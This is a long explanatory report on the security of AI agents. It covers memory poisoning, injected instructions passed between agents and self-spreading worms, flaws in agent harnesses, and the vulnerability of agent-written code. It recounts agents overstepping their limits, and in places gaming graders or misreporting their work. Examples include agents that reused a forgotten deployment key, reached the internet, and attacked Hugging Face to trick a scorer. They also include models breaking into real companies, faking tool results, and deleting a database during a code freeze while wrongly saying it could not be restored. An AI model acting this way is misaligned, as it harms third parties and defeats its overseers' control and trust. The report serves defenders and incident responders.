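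The attack succeeds only if the agent writes the note, the harness retrieves it in a later session, and the model acts on it. *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that the stored note may not match the attacker's text, because memory systems often summarise or rewrite what they save. A filter that searches the store for known attack phrases can therefore miss a summary that preserves their meaning.

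*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) measured these stages using documents, web pages and code repositories that planted false memories about a user. GPT-5.5 stored the memory in up to 99.8 percent of cases and Kimi K2.6 in up to 95 percent. When the system later retrieved such a memory, the model took the action the attacker wanted in 60 to 89 percent of evaluations. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) warns against treating the 60 to 89 percent range as the success rate of the whole attack, because it excludes sessions in which the system doesn't retrieve the memory.

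Let *w* be the chance that the agent stores the note, *r* the chance that the harness retrieves it in any one later session, and *u* the chance that the model then acts on it. The chance of harm in a given session is *w* × *r* × *u*. If *w* is 95 percent, *r* is 10 percent and *u* is 60 percent, the chance is 5.7 percent. Over *n* sessions, the chance of harm at least once is *w* × (1 − (1 − *ru*)^*n*), which is about 67 percent after twenty sessions if the sessions are independent. The 10 percent is only an illustration, but the calculation shows why memory suits an attacker. A stranger gets only one try from each bug report, but gets another try from a stored note whenever the subject comes up, without sending anything more.

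Defences against ordinary prompt injection help only partly. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* tested six classes of attack on two agents and found an average success rate of about 50 percent. Attacks succeeded more often against agents that read and wrote memory more freely. *MemPoison* (2026) found that checks made when a memory is written are much less effective against attacks that go beyond a plainly false entry, such as those that spread harmful content over several notes or make it apply only in a certain situation.

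The design of the memory also matters. *MemoryDojo* (2026) compared memory systems over many sessions and found large differences in how often poisoning succeeded, with effects at every stage from storage to retrieval. *Agent-Fence* (Puppala, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) tested eight agent designs with the same model, so the model can't explain the differences in their average rates of security failure, which ranged from 29 to 51 percent. Switching off persistent memory in two of the designs reduced two kinds of attack by up to 35 percent. The tests used an older open model and 91 question-answering tasks, so the ranking may not hold for newer agents.

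Outside laboratories, the known cases of memory poisoning are mostly advertising. Microsoft researchers found websites with "Summarize with AI" buttons that open the visitor's AI assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt asks for the summary and tells the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. Help Net Security's *That "summarize with AI" button might be manipulating you* (2026) reports 50 such prompts from 31 organisations in 14 industries over 60 days. The Decoder's *Some "Summarize with AI" buttons are secretly injecting ads* adds that the organisations were ordinary companies, one of them a security provider, and that the effect varied between assistants and over time. Microsoft counted attempts, and nobody knows how many recommendations they changed. The same method could plant a worse instruction, but so far only laboratory tests have shown poisoned memories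 leading agents to harmful actions.

### Messages from other agents

Some deployers divide a job between agents. The shop could have a triage agent read the bug reports and send short tasks to the maintenance agent, which would then no longer read text from strangers directly. This can be safer, but only if the maintenance agent treats the triage agent's messages as untrusted. Otherwise, if the triage agent copies the attacker's paragraph into a task, the maintenance agent could follow it as a trusted instruction, which is another case of the confused deputy problem.

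The security researcher Syed Anas Mohiuddin demonstrated attacks of this kind on systems connected with Google, JPMorgan Chase, the French government's digital service and others. According to the Russian-language report *ИИ-агенты могут передавать друг другу вредоносные команды через MCP* (2026), the first agent passes on the injected instruction as an ordinary task, and the second carries out what it might have refused from an outsider. In some cases the second system sent requests to internal addresses that the attacker could not reach directly. Google fixed a related flaw, rated 8 out of 10 for severity, in a tool that connects agents to databases, and the security company Rapid7 fixed one rated 2.7. Mohiuddin calls the technique "protocol pivoting", while another researcher, Markus Vervier, considers it a form of prompt injection. Vervier seems right about the mechanism, but the defender's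 problem is different, because a check at the point of entry no longer protects the systems behind it.

A worm makes each victim pass the attack on. *AgentWorm* (2026) built one for a widely used agent framework and released it on a closed testbed. A single message can start it. The infected agent changes its own core configuration, so the infection survives a restart, and then sends the attack to every new agent it meets. Across five models, the attacks succeeded 63 percent of the time. Filtering what the agent could execute helped against some payloads, but infection through skills worked on every model.

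If an infected agent meets *n* others and infects each with probability *s*, it infects *n* × *s* on average, and the worm grows when that number is above 1. If *s* is 63 percent, two contacts would be enough. This is a rough guide, since the 63 percent is an average over different attacks on a testbed the researchers built for the purpose.

A worm can spread between agents that don't talk to each other. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) studied worms stored in files that agents write and later reread, including text designed to survive summarising. In the shop, a project file that several agents use could carry such a worm, so cleaning one agent's memory would leave the source in place. Both worms are laboratory experiments.

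### The harness's own code

Every item so far passes through the harness, and ordinary programming errors there can make the system insecure even when its other parts behave correctly. For example, if the harness runs an add-on's setup script before checking whether the user has allowed the add-on, the check comes too late to stop the script.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes*, did what they believe is the first systematic audit of this layer. They studied OpenClaw, which runs with all the privileges of the person who starts it. The project published 602 security advisories between 31 January and 15 May 2026, nearly six a day. The researchers analysed 446 of them, leaving out 156 for which they couldn't recover the fix or found no code their tools could scan.

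Of these, 12 were critical, 134 high, 250 medium and 50 low in severity, so about a third were high or critical. The most common type, with 77 cases, was authorisation bypass, in which a program acts on a request from a person or process that has no right to make it. Another 31 flaws let someone reach files outside the permitted folder, and 30 let input run as a command. These are familiar errors, but in an agent they can expose the user's files, passwords and command line. Some could be exploited without any hostile text in the user's request. In one case, the agent added the project folder's name to its standing instructions without checking it, so a carefully chosen name could change those instructions.

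The researchers then measured how well existing tools find such flaws. Static analysers search source code for known patterns of error without running it. Two leading analysers, Semgrep and CodeQL, found 21.7 and 13.8 percent of the 217 most recent flaws. Their standard rules target ordinary websites, which don't build prompts or load skills. With added rules that the researchers wrote from the 229 earlier flaws, the tools found 66.8 and 75.1 percent. These percentages are somewhat high, because the researchers counted a flaw as found if the tool reported anything in a file that the later fix changed.

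The rules did worst at finding omissions. If a list of forbidden addresses lacks one entry, the code looks the same as correct code, and the better of the two tools found only half of such flaws.

The rules also raise many false alarms. On the current version of OpenClaw, each tool produced roughly 3,500 findings. One reviewer checked 25 from each tool and judged three of each 25 (12 percent) to be real instances of the pattern. All six came from narrow rules that look for a specific mistake, not from the broad rules that produced the most findings.

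Zhang and colleagues expect other local agents to have similar weaknesses, but they tested only OpenClaw. The count of 602 advisories partly reflects how many people were looking for flaws, and an advisory doesn't show that anyone exploited the flaw it describes. But the researchers cite a finding by the security company Bitsight that outsiders could reach tens of thousands of agents over the internet and run code on them. A flaw in the harness stays open in each of those copies until its owner installs the fix.

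## Harmful actions that no attacker and no operator asked for

An agent can cause a security incident through an uninstructed action, one that neither its operator nor an attacker directed it to take. It may do this because getting round a rule is the quickest way to finish its task. Between July and October 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed roughly 30 such cases from training and testing, according to TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion article by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga. By his own tally, the real number is probably over 80. About half of the incidents reached an outside party.

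### How a blocked step becomes an incident

Suppose the shop's agent has fixed a bug on the order page and tries to deploy the fix. The deployment system refuses because the shop requires a developer's approval for changes to that page. The harness adds the refusal to the context as text, like any other tool result. An employee would understand the refusal as the shop's decision, but the model may treat it as a fault to work around.

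The model could report the refusal and stop, or it could look for another way to deploy. Suppose it finds a deployment key that a former developer left in an old configuration file, and writes a command that uses it. The deployment system accepts the command because it checks whether the key is valid, not who is using it. The customer gets her fix, which may be a good one, but the agent has bypassed the approval rule. The developers will learn this from the closing message only if the model mentions it.

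A model keeps looking partly because of how developers train it. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, a grader scores the results, and training makes the behaviour behind high scores more likely. If the score depends only on the result, a forbidden route gets the same score as a permitted one, and the model may learn to take it. Researchers call this reward hacking. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that had to recreate a software package. It used a previously unknown flaw in its testing interface to reach the original, copied it and received a high reward. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), agents in one training run increasingly probed the systems around them when their intended tools were missing or broken.

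Sometimes a written instruction is the only thing preventing an agent from causing harm. In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with the agent of Replit, a company whose customers create software by describing it. He had declared a code freeze, which prohibited any changes, but the agent deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. It also told him, wrongly, that he couldn't restore the data. Lemkin described the episode publicly, and Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and promised to separate test databases from live ones. The freeze had existed only as text in the agent's context, and the agent's account had permission to delete the database. The damage was limited to Lemkin's project, and he recovered his data.

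### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The most severe case OpenAI has identified began in its own research systems in May 2026. The company was training new models in sandboxes, many without internet access, and intended most of the agents to work alone. The agents could install software through Artifactory, OpenAI's internal package service. On 12 May an agent left a note there asking other agents for a missing file. Other agents found notes like this and added their own. By 26 May an agent had also used the service to reach the internet.

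OpenAI had several chances to notice. An internal team saw the message-board activity and the forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June, according to Axios, a monitoring tool raised an alert. The staff on call traced it to the message board but decided the evaluation could continue. On 4 July the agents' traffic brought the package service down. The security team opened an incident the next day, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service, which also wiped the board. The people leading that response didn't know about the board or what it meant, and the evaluations resumed. By 8 July the agents had a new board and a new way to reach the internet.

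The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of 898 tasks in which a model has to exploit a flaw in a program and retrieve a secret string called a flag. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of these tasks, and those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed on the board. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises an inquiry by two outside research organisations, METR and Redwood Research. Within four hours, the agents worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks. But some had read the benchmark's published paper and concluded that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag. They set out to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick it, and this was the most common reason agents gave for joining the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

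On 10 July an agent found Hugging Face credentials on the public internet. From 11 July the agents ran their own code on the company's production servers (41 of them, Axios reports) and downloaded four private code repositories. About 1,200 agents used the message board that week, and about 700 joined the attack. The attack gained them nothing because OpenAI was using a version of the scorer that didn't check how an agent had found its flag.

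Hugging Face discovered the intrusion itself, with an automated system that uses language models to sort security alerts. When it published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, it knew that an autonomous agent system was responsible but not whose it was. It had found unauthorised access to some internal datasets and several credentials, but no tampering with its public models and datasets. Staff closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials and informed law enforcement.

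Hugging Face staff first tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, but the models' safeguards blocked the work because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Staff instead ran an open model, GLM-5.2, on the company's own machines to go through more than 17,000 recorded events. Hugging Face now advises other defenders to have such a model ready before they need it.

OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July. By then the agents had administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters too. The company linked them to the Hugging Face incident on 20 July and disclosed this the next day. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI found out when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. In later updates to its first notice, OpenAI (2026) reported that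 the agents had also used four accounts on four other services, and that it had deactivated the research model behind most of the activity.

### Anthropic's tests, an Australian portal and other cases

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the company's review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, the earliest from April, its Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations. The models' task was to attack a fictional target and find a flag. According to the prompt, they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that provided the test environment.

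In four runs, the fictional target shared its name with a real company's website. Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the fictional target, attacked the real website and got into a database with several hundred rows of production data. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The package was online for about an hour, and 15 real systems installed and ran it. One was a security company's malware scanner, and the model used its credentials to get further into that company. In the sixth run, an unreleased research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It later concluded that the target was real, and stopped.

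Anthropic began its review on 23 July and halted all its cybersecurity evaluations the same day. It sent word to the three organisations on 27 July and published on 30 July. At first it could reach only two of the organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

An agent can also act like this outside a hacking exercise. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching government spending on medicines ran into access restrictions on an Australian government portal, found a way around them and opened non-public files. According to an opinion article in Infosecurity Magazine, Services Australia, the agency responsible for the Medicare health scheme, only heard about this 84 days later, on 10 September.

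The same article describes a much quicker response at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. During an evaluation, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and created fake identities to persuade the human maintainer to approve it. The institute was monitoring its systems at the time and detected unusual data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that can hide where traffic comes from. Staff contained the incident within an hour, whereas Anthropic found its earliest incidents about three months later by reading old transcripts.

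In other cases, nobody has settled who was responsible. RubyGems, a public registry for Ruby software, had to pause new sign-ups in May 2026 because of an attack involving hundreds of packages. The law firm Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) recounts that independent researchers later attributed the attack to OpenAI's agents because some package names contained "oai" and the code looked machine-written. OpenAI has said that it is investigating. The attribution is plausible, since OpenAI's agents did reach the internet that month, but anyone can put "oai" in a package name, and human attackers also use models to write code.

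The lawyers also mention reports of attempted break-ins at the US Department of Commerce and the Securities and Exchange Commission, and of more than 16,500 scans of the United Nations' website. A scan only looks for weaknesses, so the scans don't show that anyone got in. OpenAI has notified "dozens of third parties" about its agents' activity.

### Misaligned strategy, faulty test or misconfiguration

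OpenAI and Anthropic explain their incidents differently. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, OpenAI concluded that alignment (the match between a model's behaviour and what its developers want) had failed as much as security. Anthropic regards its own cases as closer to "a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure".

Misconfiguration explains how Anthropic's models reached outsiders, but it explains little about how OpenAI's did. Anthropic believed Irregular's machines were offline. If they had been, Anthropic's three incidents would not have happened unless the models had found a way out, and they showed no sign of trying. OpenAI's security team closed a route out in early July, and the agents found another almost at once.

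The false briefing also does not explain everything that Anthropic's models did once they were online. In all four of its runs, Opus 4.7 eventually wrote in its reasoning that the system was real, but it carried on. Mythos 5 wrote early on that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then decided that it was in a simulation, partly because the system's calendar read 2026. To register an account, it needed an email address, which required a phone number, so it tried several ways to get money for one. A human tester with the same false briefing might have attacked the wrong company, but would probably have stopped at one of those steps. Anthropic accepts that this behaviour was "short of ideal" whatever the model believed.

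The word "misaligned" understates how much OpenAI's test set-up was to blame. Twenty-two percent of the tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and the agents rarely gave up. The company had also switched off the safeguards it applies to its public products. It later measured how often a model compromises infrastructure during ExploitGym, and found that ChatGPT's normal harness and standing instructions could reduce the rate more than a hundredfold. ExploitGym also tells the model to exploit something, so its agents start much closer to a break-in than an agent fixing a shop's order page.

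But the set-up can't be the whole explanation. The agents had started leaving notes and getting online during training in May, before the July evaluations, and the Australian case involved an ordinary research task. Some agents also noted that what they were doing was wrong. One wrote that the attack on Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" but continued. Another paused before running code on Hugging Face's systems, then resumed when a fellow agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Other agents read the same board, called the activity unethical and declined to take part. Because agents behaved differently in near-identical conditions, it is hard to predict the next run from a few good ones.

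There is little sign that any of these models had a goal beyond the task. Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's technical review, said in Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously. Greenblatt reports that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people, although more than 7 percent of the transcripts contained tool results that an agent had deliberately faked, most of them as tests that were easy to notice.

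The best explanation is that training had made OpenAI's models too willing to use forbidden means, and that the test conditions turned this willingness into an attack by hundreds of agents. A web shop's agent would also meet many blocked steps and forgotten keys, but under far less extreme conditions, so it would probably use forbidden means much less often. Nobody has published a good estimate of how often.

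The companies also investigated themselves. METR and Redwood Research took no payment, but their agreement with OpenAI limited them to studying the agents' behaviour, and nearly all their data came from a single week. METR now wants independent investigators to look for root causes. According to The Decoder, the investigators would examine whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's remedies would address it. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

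### The guidance of October 2026

On 16 October 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), National Security Agency (NSA) and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten voluntary practices for handling such incidents. Their central term is "SI control incident". SI stands for "super intelligence", the term that a recent executive order requires federal agencies to use for artificial intelligence in official communications, according to ExecutiveGov.

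A control incident occurs when one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. These may be explicit or implicit, but they must be meant to define the scope of the task or ensure human oversight. A near-miss is an event that didn't become an incident but presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. The National Law Review lists the agencies' examples from outside computer security, such as unauthorised payments and control of machinery.

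The shop agent's use of the old deployment key would be a control incident, because it bypassed the approval rule. The surname command that deleted 41,000 accounts is harder to classify. Nobody told the agent to delete them, but it acted within its permissions and broke no written rule. The deletion counts as a control incident only if the shop had an implicit policy against deleting good customers' accounts, and any shopkeeper would say it did.

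The agencies, as quoted in The Vanguard USA, call an action uninstructed only if neither the operator nor "any adversarial source" directed it. Under this definition, if an attacker's bug report makes the agent publish the customer table, the action counts as instructed, even though the shop never asked for it.

In an ordinary cybersecurity incident, a computer system is the target, and responders look for the attacker and how they got in. In a control incident, the agent is the source of the problem, and there is no attacker to shut out. Responders have to find out why the agent strayed from its task and whether others would do the same, so the agencies advise them to investigate similar agents. The two kinds can overlap, as they did in July, when OpenAI had a control incident and Hugging Face had an intrusion.

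When an investigation starts, the shop may not know whether an attacker caused the incident. An unexpected deployment with an old key could result from injected text or from the model's own search, so the developers have to check what was in the model's context. Messages between agents complicate the distinction. The agent that resumed at the word "GO" was following an instruction, but the instruction came from another of OpenAI's agents, which was neither the operator nor an adversary in the usual sense.

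The ten practices follow the stages of an incident:

| Stage | Practice | What operators should do | Where it mattered in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Technical controls | Apply least privilege, use each machine once, allow only listed network addresses through a monitored gateway | OpenAI's package service had internet access of its own |
| Prepare | 2. Readiness | Hold drills, score severity, use outside auditors, have senior leaders accept the risk before a run | OpenAI's staff on call let the evaluation continue on 27 June |
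| Detect | 3. Monitoring | Watch the model, harness, machine and network, and place decoys that reveal an agent outside its limits | Anthropic found incidents from April in July |
| Detect | 4. Protection of monitors | Test the monitors and keep agents away from them | OpenAI's agents altered some logs, though not the ones that mattered |
| Respond | 5. Evidence | Preserve models, environments and logs | Anthropic still had 141,006 runs to search |
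| Respond | 6. Shutdown | Stop the agent, pause similar ones, revoke credentials, remove what the agent left | A second OpenAI model used key material that earlier agents had left behind |
| Recover | 7. Verified containment | Show that the controls work before restarting | OpenAI resumed its evaluations and the agents got out again |
| Report | 8. Affected parties | Notify everyone whose systems the agent compromised | Services Australia heard after 84 days |
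| Report | 9. Government | Meet legal duties, then share further details voluntarily | Hugging Face went to law enforcement before it knew whose agents were responsible |
| Report | 10. The public | Publish as early as feasible | Hugging Face's notice came five days before OpenAI's |

Under the first practice, operators should expect agents to find and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities frequently. Operators who expect this have to check for these weaknesses whether or not a developer has trained the model badly, so the dispute over causes is less important for planning.

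### Stopping an agent and starting it again

Switching off the shop's agent would leave the old deployment key working. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports a more general point from participants in a May 2026 NIST workshop, that isolating a single machine may not contain an agent that can reach several connected services. On 19 July, according to Axios, OpenAI saw a model in a separate test find signing-key material that earlier agents had left behind and use it to create a new administrator credential.

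The shop's developers should therefore revoke the agent's own credentials and the key it found, then review or withdraw the version it deployed. They should also check its stored notes, because if the agent has recorded that the old key works when the deployment system refuses, its next session may start with that advice.

How quickly staff stop an agent depends on whether they must justify stopping it or letting it continue. On 27 June OpenAI's staff let the evaluation run because they saw no need to stop it. Under OpenAI's new rule for the most severe alerts, responders are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This will sometimes interrupt harmless work, but it also means that an alert nobody understands leads to a pause. That would have been the better outcome in June.

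Before a restart, the agencies want operators to rebuild from verified copies, deal with the flaws that the agent used, and confirm that monitoring, network limits and shutdown mechanisms work. They suggest replaying the incident to see whether the stronger controls would have caught it. The shop would do this by sending the same commands to the deployment system again and checking that it now rejects the old key.

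Such a replay tests the controls and not the model, which may choose different steps next time. The developers could also recreate the refused deployment and run the agent again, but they would need many runs. The formula for repeated injection attempts also applies here: an agent that misbehaves in 14 percent of independent runs would still produce 20 clean runs in a row about one time in twenty. Ruling out a rate of 1 percent with the same confidence would take about 300 clean runs. No team will do that many runs for every blocked step, so the controls have to work even when the model behaves badly.

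If the incident happened during training, the agencies recommend "training-safe recovery", which means restarting in a way that neither reinforces the behaviour nor makes it harder to detect later. For example, penalising a model for writing about cheating might teach it to cheat without writing about it.

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release and now requires monitoring of the models' reasoning in all tool-using training and evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. It is also expanding its use of graders that reward a model for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. For ordinary deployers, this is the most promising of the changes because it rewards the model for stopping when it meets a refusal.

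### What the victims can do

In TechRadar, Mitiga's co-founder objects that the agencies wrote for laboratories. The guidance is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, although the agencies add that it may also apply to deployers. None of the organisations that the agents harmed was training or testing an agent at the time. He also objects that the definition leaves out prompt injection, and that the monitoring practice omits the login systems and access tokens through which a deployed agent acts. Laboratories have to revoke only the credentials they control, so the victims must find and cancel the rest.

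His strongest point is that these incidents may come to light too late for those affected to check their logs. OpenAI took 84 days to tell Australia. An Anthropic model sent a fabricated tip to the Philadelphia police on 18 July, and it went undetected for 72 days. Google needed about four months to confirm that its Gemini model had broken into three companies in May. Many organisations keep their logs for 90 days. With that limit, the police would have had 18 days left to check their records and the Australians would have had six, while the three companies' records would have been gone.

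His company sells security services, and some of his complaints are better than others. Leaving out prompt injection seems reasonable, because existing incident-response guidance already deals with attackers. The practices also tell laboratories to notify affected parties, including those whose systems an agent only passed through. But the practices are voluntary, and a laboratory can notify people only about incidents it has discovered. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, but most of the other victims did not, and a small company that installed a malicious package is much less likely to.

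MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* describes a planned revision of NIST's general guidance on incident response, Special Publication 800-61. One part would cover cybersecurity incidents that involve AI systems. NIST is considering a second part on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions, which would apply to the shop's agent and its borrowed deployment key.

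## How agents change the writing, reviewing and attacking of software

An agent can do what its operator asked, break no rule, and still leave a security flaw that an outsider finds months later. Human developers write such flaws too. Software teams catch some of them through checks between the request for a change and its deployment, but agents weaken several of those checks.

### One change, made in two ways

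Suppose a customer asks the web shop for a way to download invoices for old orders. The new page takes an order number and returns the invoice as a PDF. It also has to check that the order belongs to the logged-in customer. Without that check, the page works in normal use, but anyone who changes the order number in the web address can read another customer's name, address and purchases.

With an assistant, a developer asks for the code, reads it and pastes it into the project. She knows how the shop's login works, so she may notice that the new code never uses it. She also chooses the PDF package. She then opens a pull request, a proposal to change the shared code, and a colleague reads it before merging. The build server tests the new version and deploys it.

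The maintenance agent gets the same request in the form of a bug report. It looks in the repository for something similar, finds an old page for downloading packing slips, copies its approach, installs a PDF package, runs the tests and opens the pull request. At level 4, no person has seen any of this yet.

| Check | With an assistant | With an agent |
|---|---|---|
| The author's understanding | The developer has read the code and knows the system around it | Code can enter the repository before anyone understands it |
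| Choice of dependencies | She decides which package to install | The agent installs one as a small step in a longer task |
| Human review | A colleague reads changes about as fast as other colleagues write them | Changes can arrive faster than people can read them |
| Secrets in the build system | The build server usually runs code that a person has read | New code and packages can run next to the secrets before anyone has read them |

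The last row matters because a build system needs secrets, such as the key that deploys to the live shop. Many packages run their own script during installation. If the agent installs a package on a machine that holds the key, the script can copy it before anyone reviews the pull request. The package that Claude Mythos 5 published during Anthropic's tests obtained credentials this way. Jha and colleagues write that coding agents often need a connection to the build pipeline and sometimes access to production services.

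In *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security*, Jost, Horstmann and colleagues (2026) had 159 developers write a small web application with no AI, the free version of Google's Gemini, or the paid version. The three groups' security scores did not differ significantly, but developers with more programming experience wrote more secure code. The researchers had told all participants to pay attention to security, and the study could have missed a small effect of the tool. Gemini was only an assistant, so participants still decided what went into the finished program.

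### Flaws in agent-written code

*Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) removed the code around each of 150 real vulnerabilities, at three sizes: a function, a whole file, or a large part of the project. Six agents wrote the missing code from a description that never mentioned security. Hidden tests then checked whether the program worked and whether an attack on it succeeded. Depending on the agent, 74 to 91 percent of the solutions worked, but the share that both worked and withstood the attack was only 25.1 percent for the best agent, which used Claude Fable 5, and 16.4 percent for the weakest.

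In one task, Kimi K3 had to write code that imports an archive of files in YAML, a common text format for data. It wrote 207 lines and its own test script with 33 checks. The code passed all 14 hidden functional tests but failed all four security tests because it used the YAML reader's default mode, which lets an uploaded file choose program components to load. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol used the safe mode.

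The agents did best on memory errors, such as writing past the end of a buffer, where 34 percent of solutions both worked and were secure. The figure was 18 percent for access control and under 1 percent for information exposure. Wu and colleagues argue that a good model adds bounds checks unasked because they are part of writing code well. Rules about who may see what are, in their view, policies that the description leaves out. The shop's invoice page has a flaw of this second kind.

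Adding one sentence that asked for secure code raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 24.7 to 46.2 percent and hardly changed how often its code worked. More than half the tasks still failed, and the added sentence did little to reduce information exposure.

These numbers don't measure the share of ordinary agent-written code that is secure. Wu and colleagues deliberately chose difficult cases, gave each agent one attempt, and had no people do the same tasks. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) describes another benchmark, SecureVibeBench, in which the best agent scored 23.8 percent on 105 tasks in C and C++. Both benchmarks build their tasks from places where developers once introduced a vulnerability. Those developers would therefore score close to zero, which makes an agent's 25 percent hard to interpret. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?*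 (2026) criticizes security benchmarks for AI-written code more generally because they typically lack a matched human baseline.

*Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) compared 33,596 pull requests by five commercial agents with 4,027 by people, all from public GitHub projects between December 2024 and July 2025. A program searched the added code for suspicious patterns, such as a password written into the source. It found at least one in 2.9 percent of the agents' pull requests and 4.6 percent of the human ones. The share varied considerably between agents. It was 9.5 percent for Claude Code, though its pull requests were about eight times the usual size.

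This result doesn't necessarily contradict the benchmarks, because the two methods detect different flaws. A pattern search can find a password in the source but not a missing ownership check, and the scanners had the same limitation with OpenClaw's code. People also choose which tasks to give an agent and may pick the safer ones, and the agents in the sample are over a year old. I take Kraishan's figures as evidence that agents don't add large numbers of crude mistakes to popular projects, and the benchmarks as evidence that agents often miss unstated rules.

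Coding agents are also more likely to write insecure code when similar code in the project is insecure. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) gave agents the same 20 tasks twice in real C and C++ projects, changing only whether similar code elsewhere in the project was secure. Across five models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, the share of secure solutions was on average 35 percentage points lower when the similar code was insecure. GPT-5.6 Sol's share fell from 91 to 42 percent. The share of secure solutions was only 3.4 points lower than in an empty project when the insecure code belonged to separate web applications that the agent didn't need to read. Warning the agents not to copy bugs helped, but they still copied some.

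Sun and colleagues needed projects with a similar piece of code to alter, and a first search found such code for only 253 of 804 candidate flaws, so many changes give an agent no bad example to copy. In the shop, the agent can copy the old packing-slip page, and if that page lacks an ownership check, the invoice page will probably lack one too.

### Review at one company

A reviewer could catch a missing check if they have time to look. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer. The company reached it about ten months later, when roughly 90 percent of pull requests were labelled as AI-written.

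The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level and the number of reviewers to 1.5 times, so the average reviewer had about twice as many to review.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The number of pull requests without human review rose more than the first row suggests, because the total also grew. For every 100 pull requests at the start, 11 had no human review. There were later 310 for every original 100, and about 99 of those had no human review, nine times as many. Reviewers commented on about 65 of the 310, up from 39 of the original 100, so they were doing more work but still falling behind.

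The share of pull requests that developers merged stayed flat, and the share of reverts, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. That seems right, since developers would have reverted more of the agents' changes if those changes had often broken the product.

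The merge and revert rates provide very little evidence about security. The merge rate depends on how strict the reviewers are, and the company had changed its review process and began approving some changes automatically late in the period. Developers revert a change only if somebody notices a problem. The invoice page produces no error and no complaint, so nobody would revert it before a stranger had read someone else's invoice. Even then, the developers would probably add the missing check and keep the page, which would not count as a revert. He and colleagues had no data on vulnerabilities or security incidents, and they acknowledge that their measures miss defects of this kind.

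The company was also an unusually keen adopter with no limit on its AI budget. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations, most of them prominent AI developers. Over the whole period, people reviewed about 80 percent of the pull requests without traces of AI, and the rate for those with traces was typically 8 percentage points lower. Weighting the figures by contributor removes the gap, which suggests that it comes from a minority of very active people. For contributors classed as "fleet operators", the rate dropped below 30 percent. But their rate was already only about 50 percent in early 2024, before agentic tools were in use, so agents seem to have amplified an existing habit of leaving pull requests unreviewed.

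### Package names that models invent

The shop's agent also needs a PDF package. Models sometimes write the name of a package that doesn't exist, and an attacker can exploit this by registering the name, a method known as slopsquatting. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) describes an attacker who asks popular models many programming questions, collects the invented names and uploads malware under them. Neither PyPI nor npm, the main registry for JavaScript, reviews a first upload. When a model later gives a developer one of these names, the installer fetches the attacker's package and the malware runs.

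Churilov asked each of five models released between October 2025 and March 2026 about 40,000 programming questions. Between 3.6 and 5.0 percent of the packages they mentioned did not exist, about the same as for the best commercial models of 2024. All five models invented the same 104 names, so an attacker who registered one of them could reach users of several companies' products.

Few attackers seem to have taken the opportunity so far. Somebody registered about 1 percent of the invented names within six months, and the rate was not detectably higher for names on a list that Churilov had accidentally left public. But at least 23 names that the models suggested had hosted malware before the registries removed it, and malware appeared under one invented name after the test.

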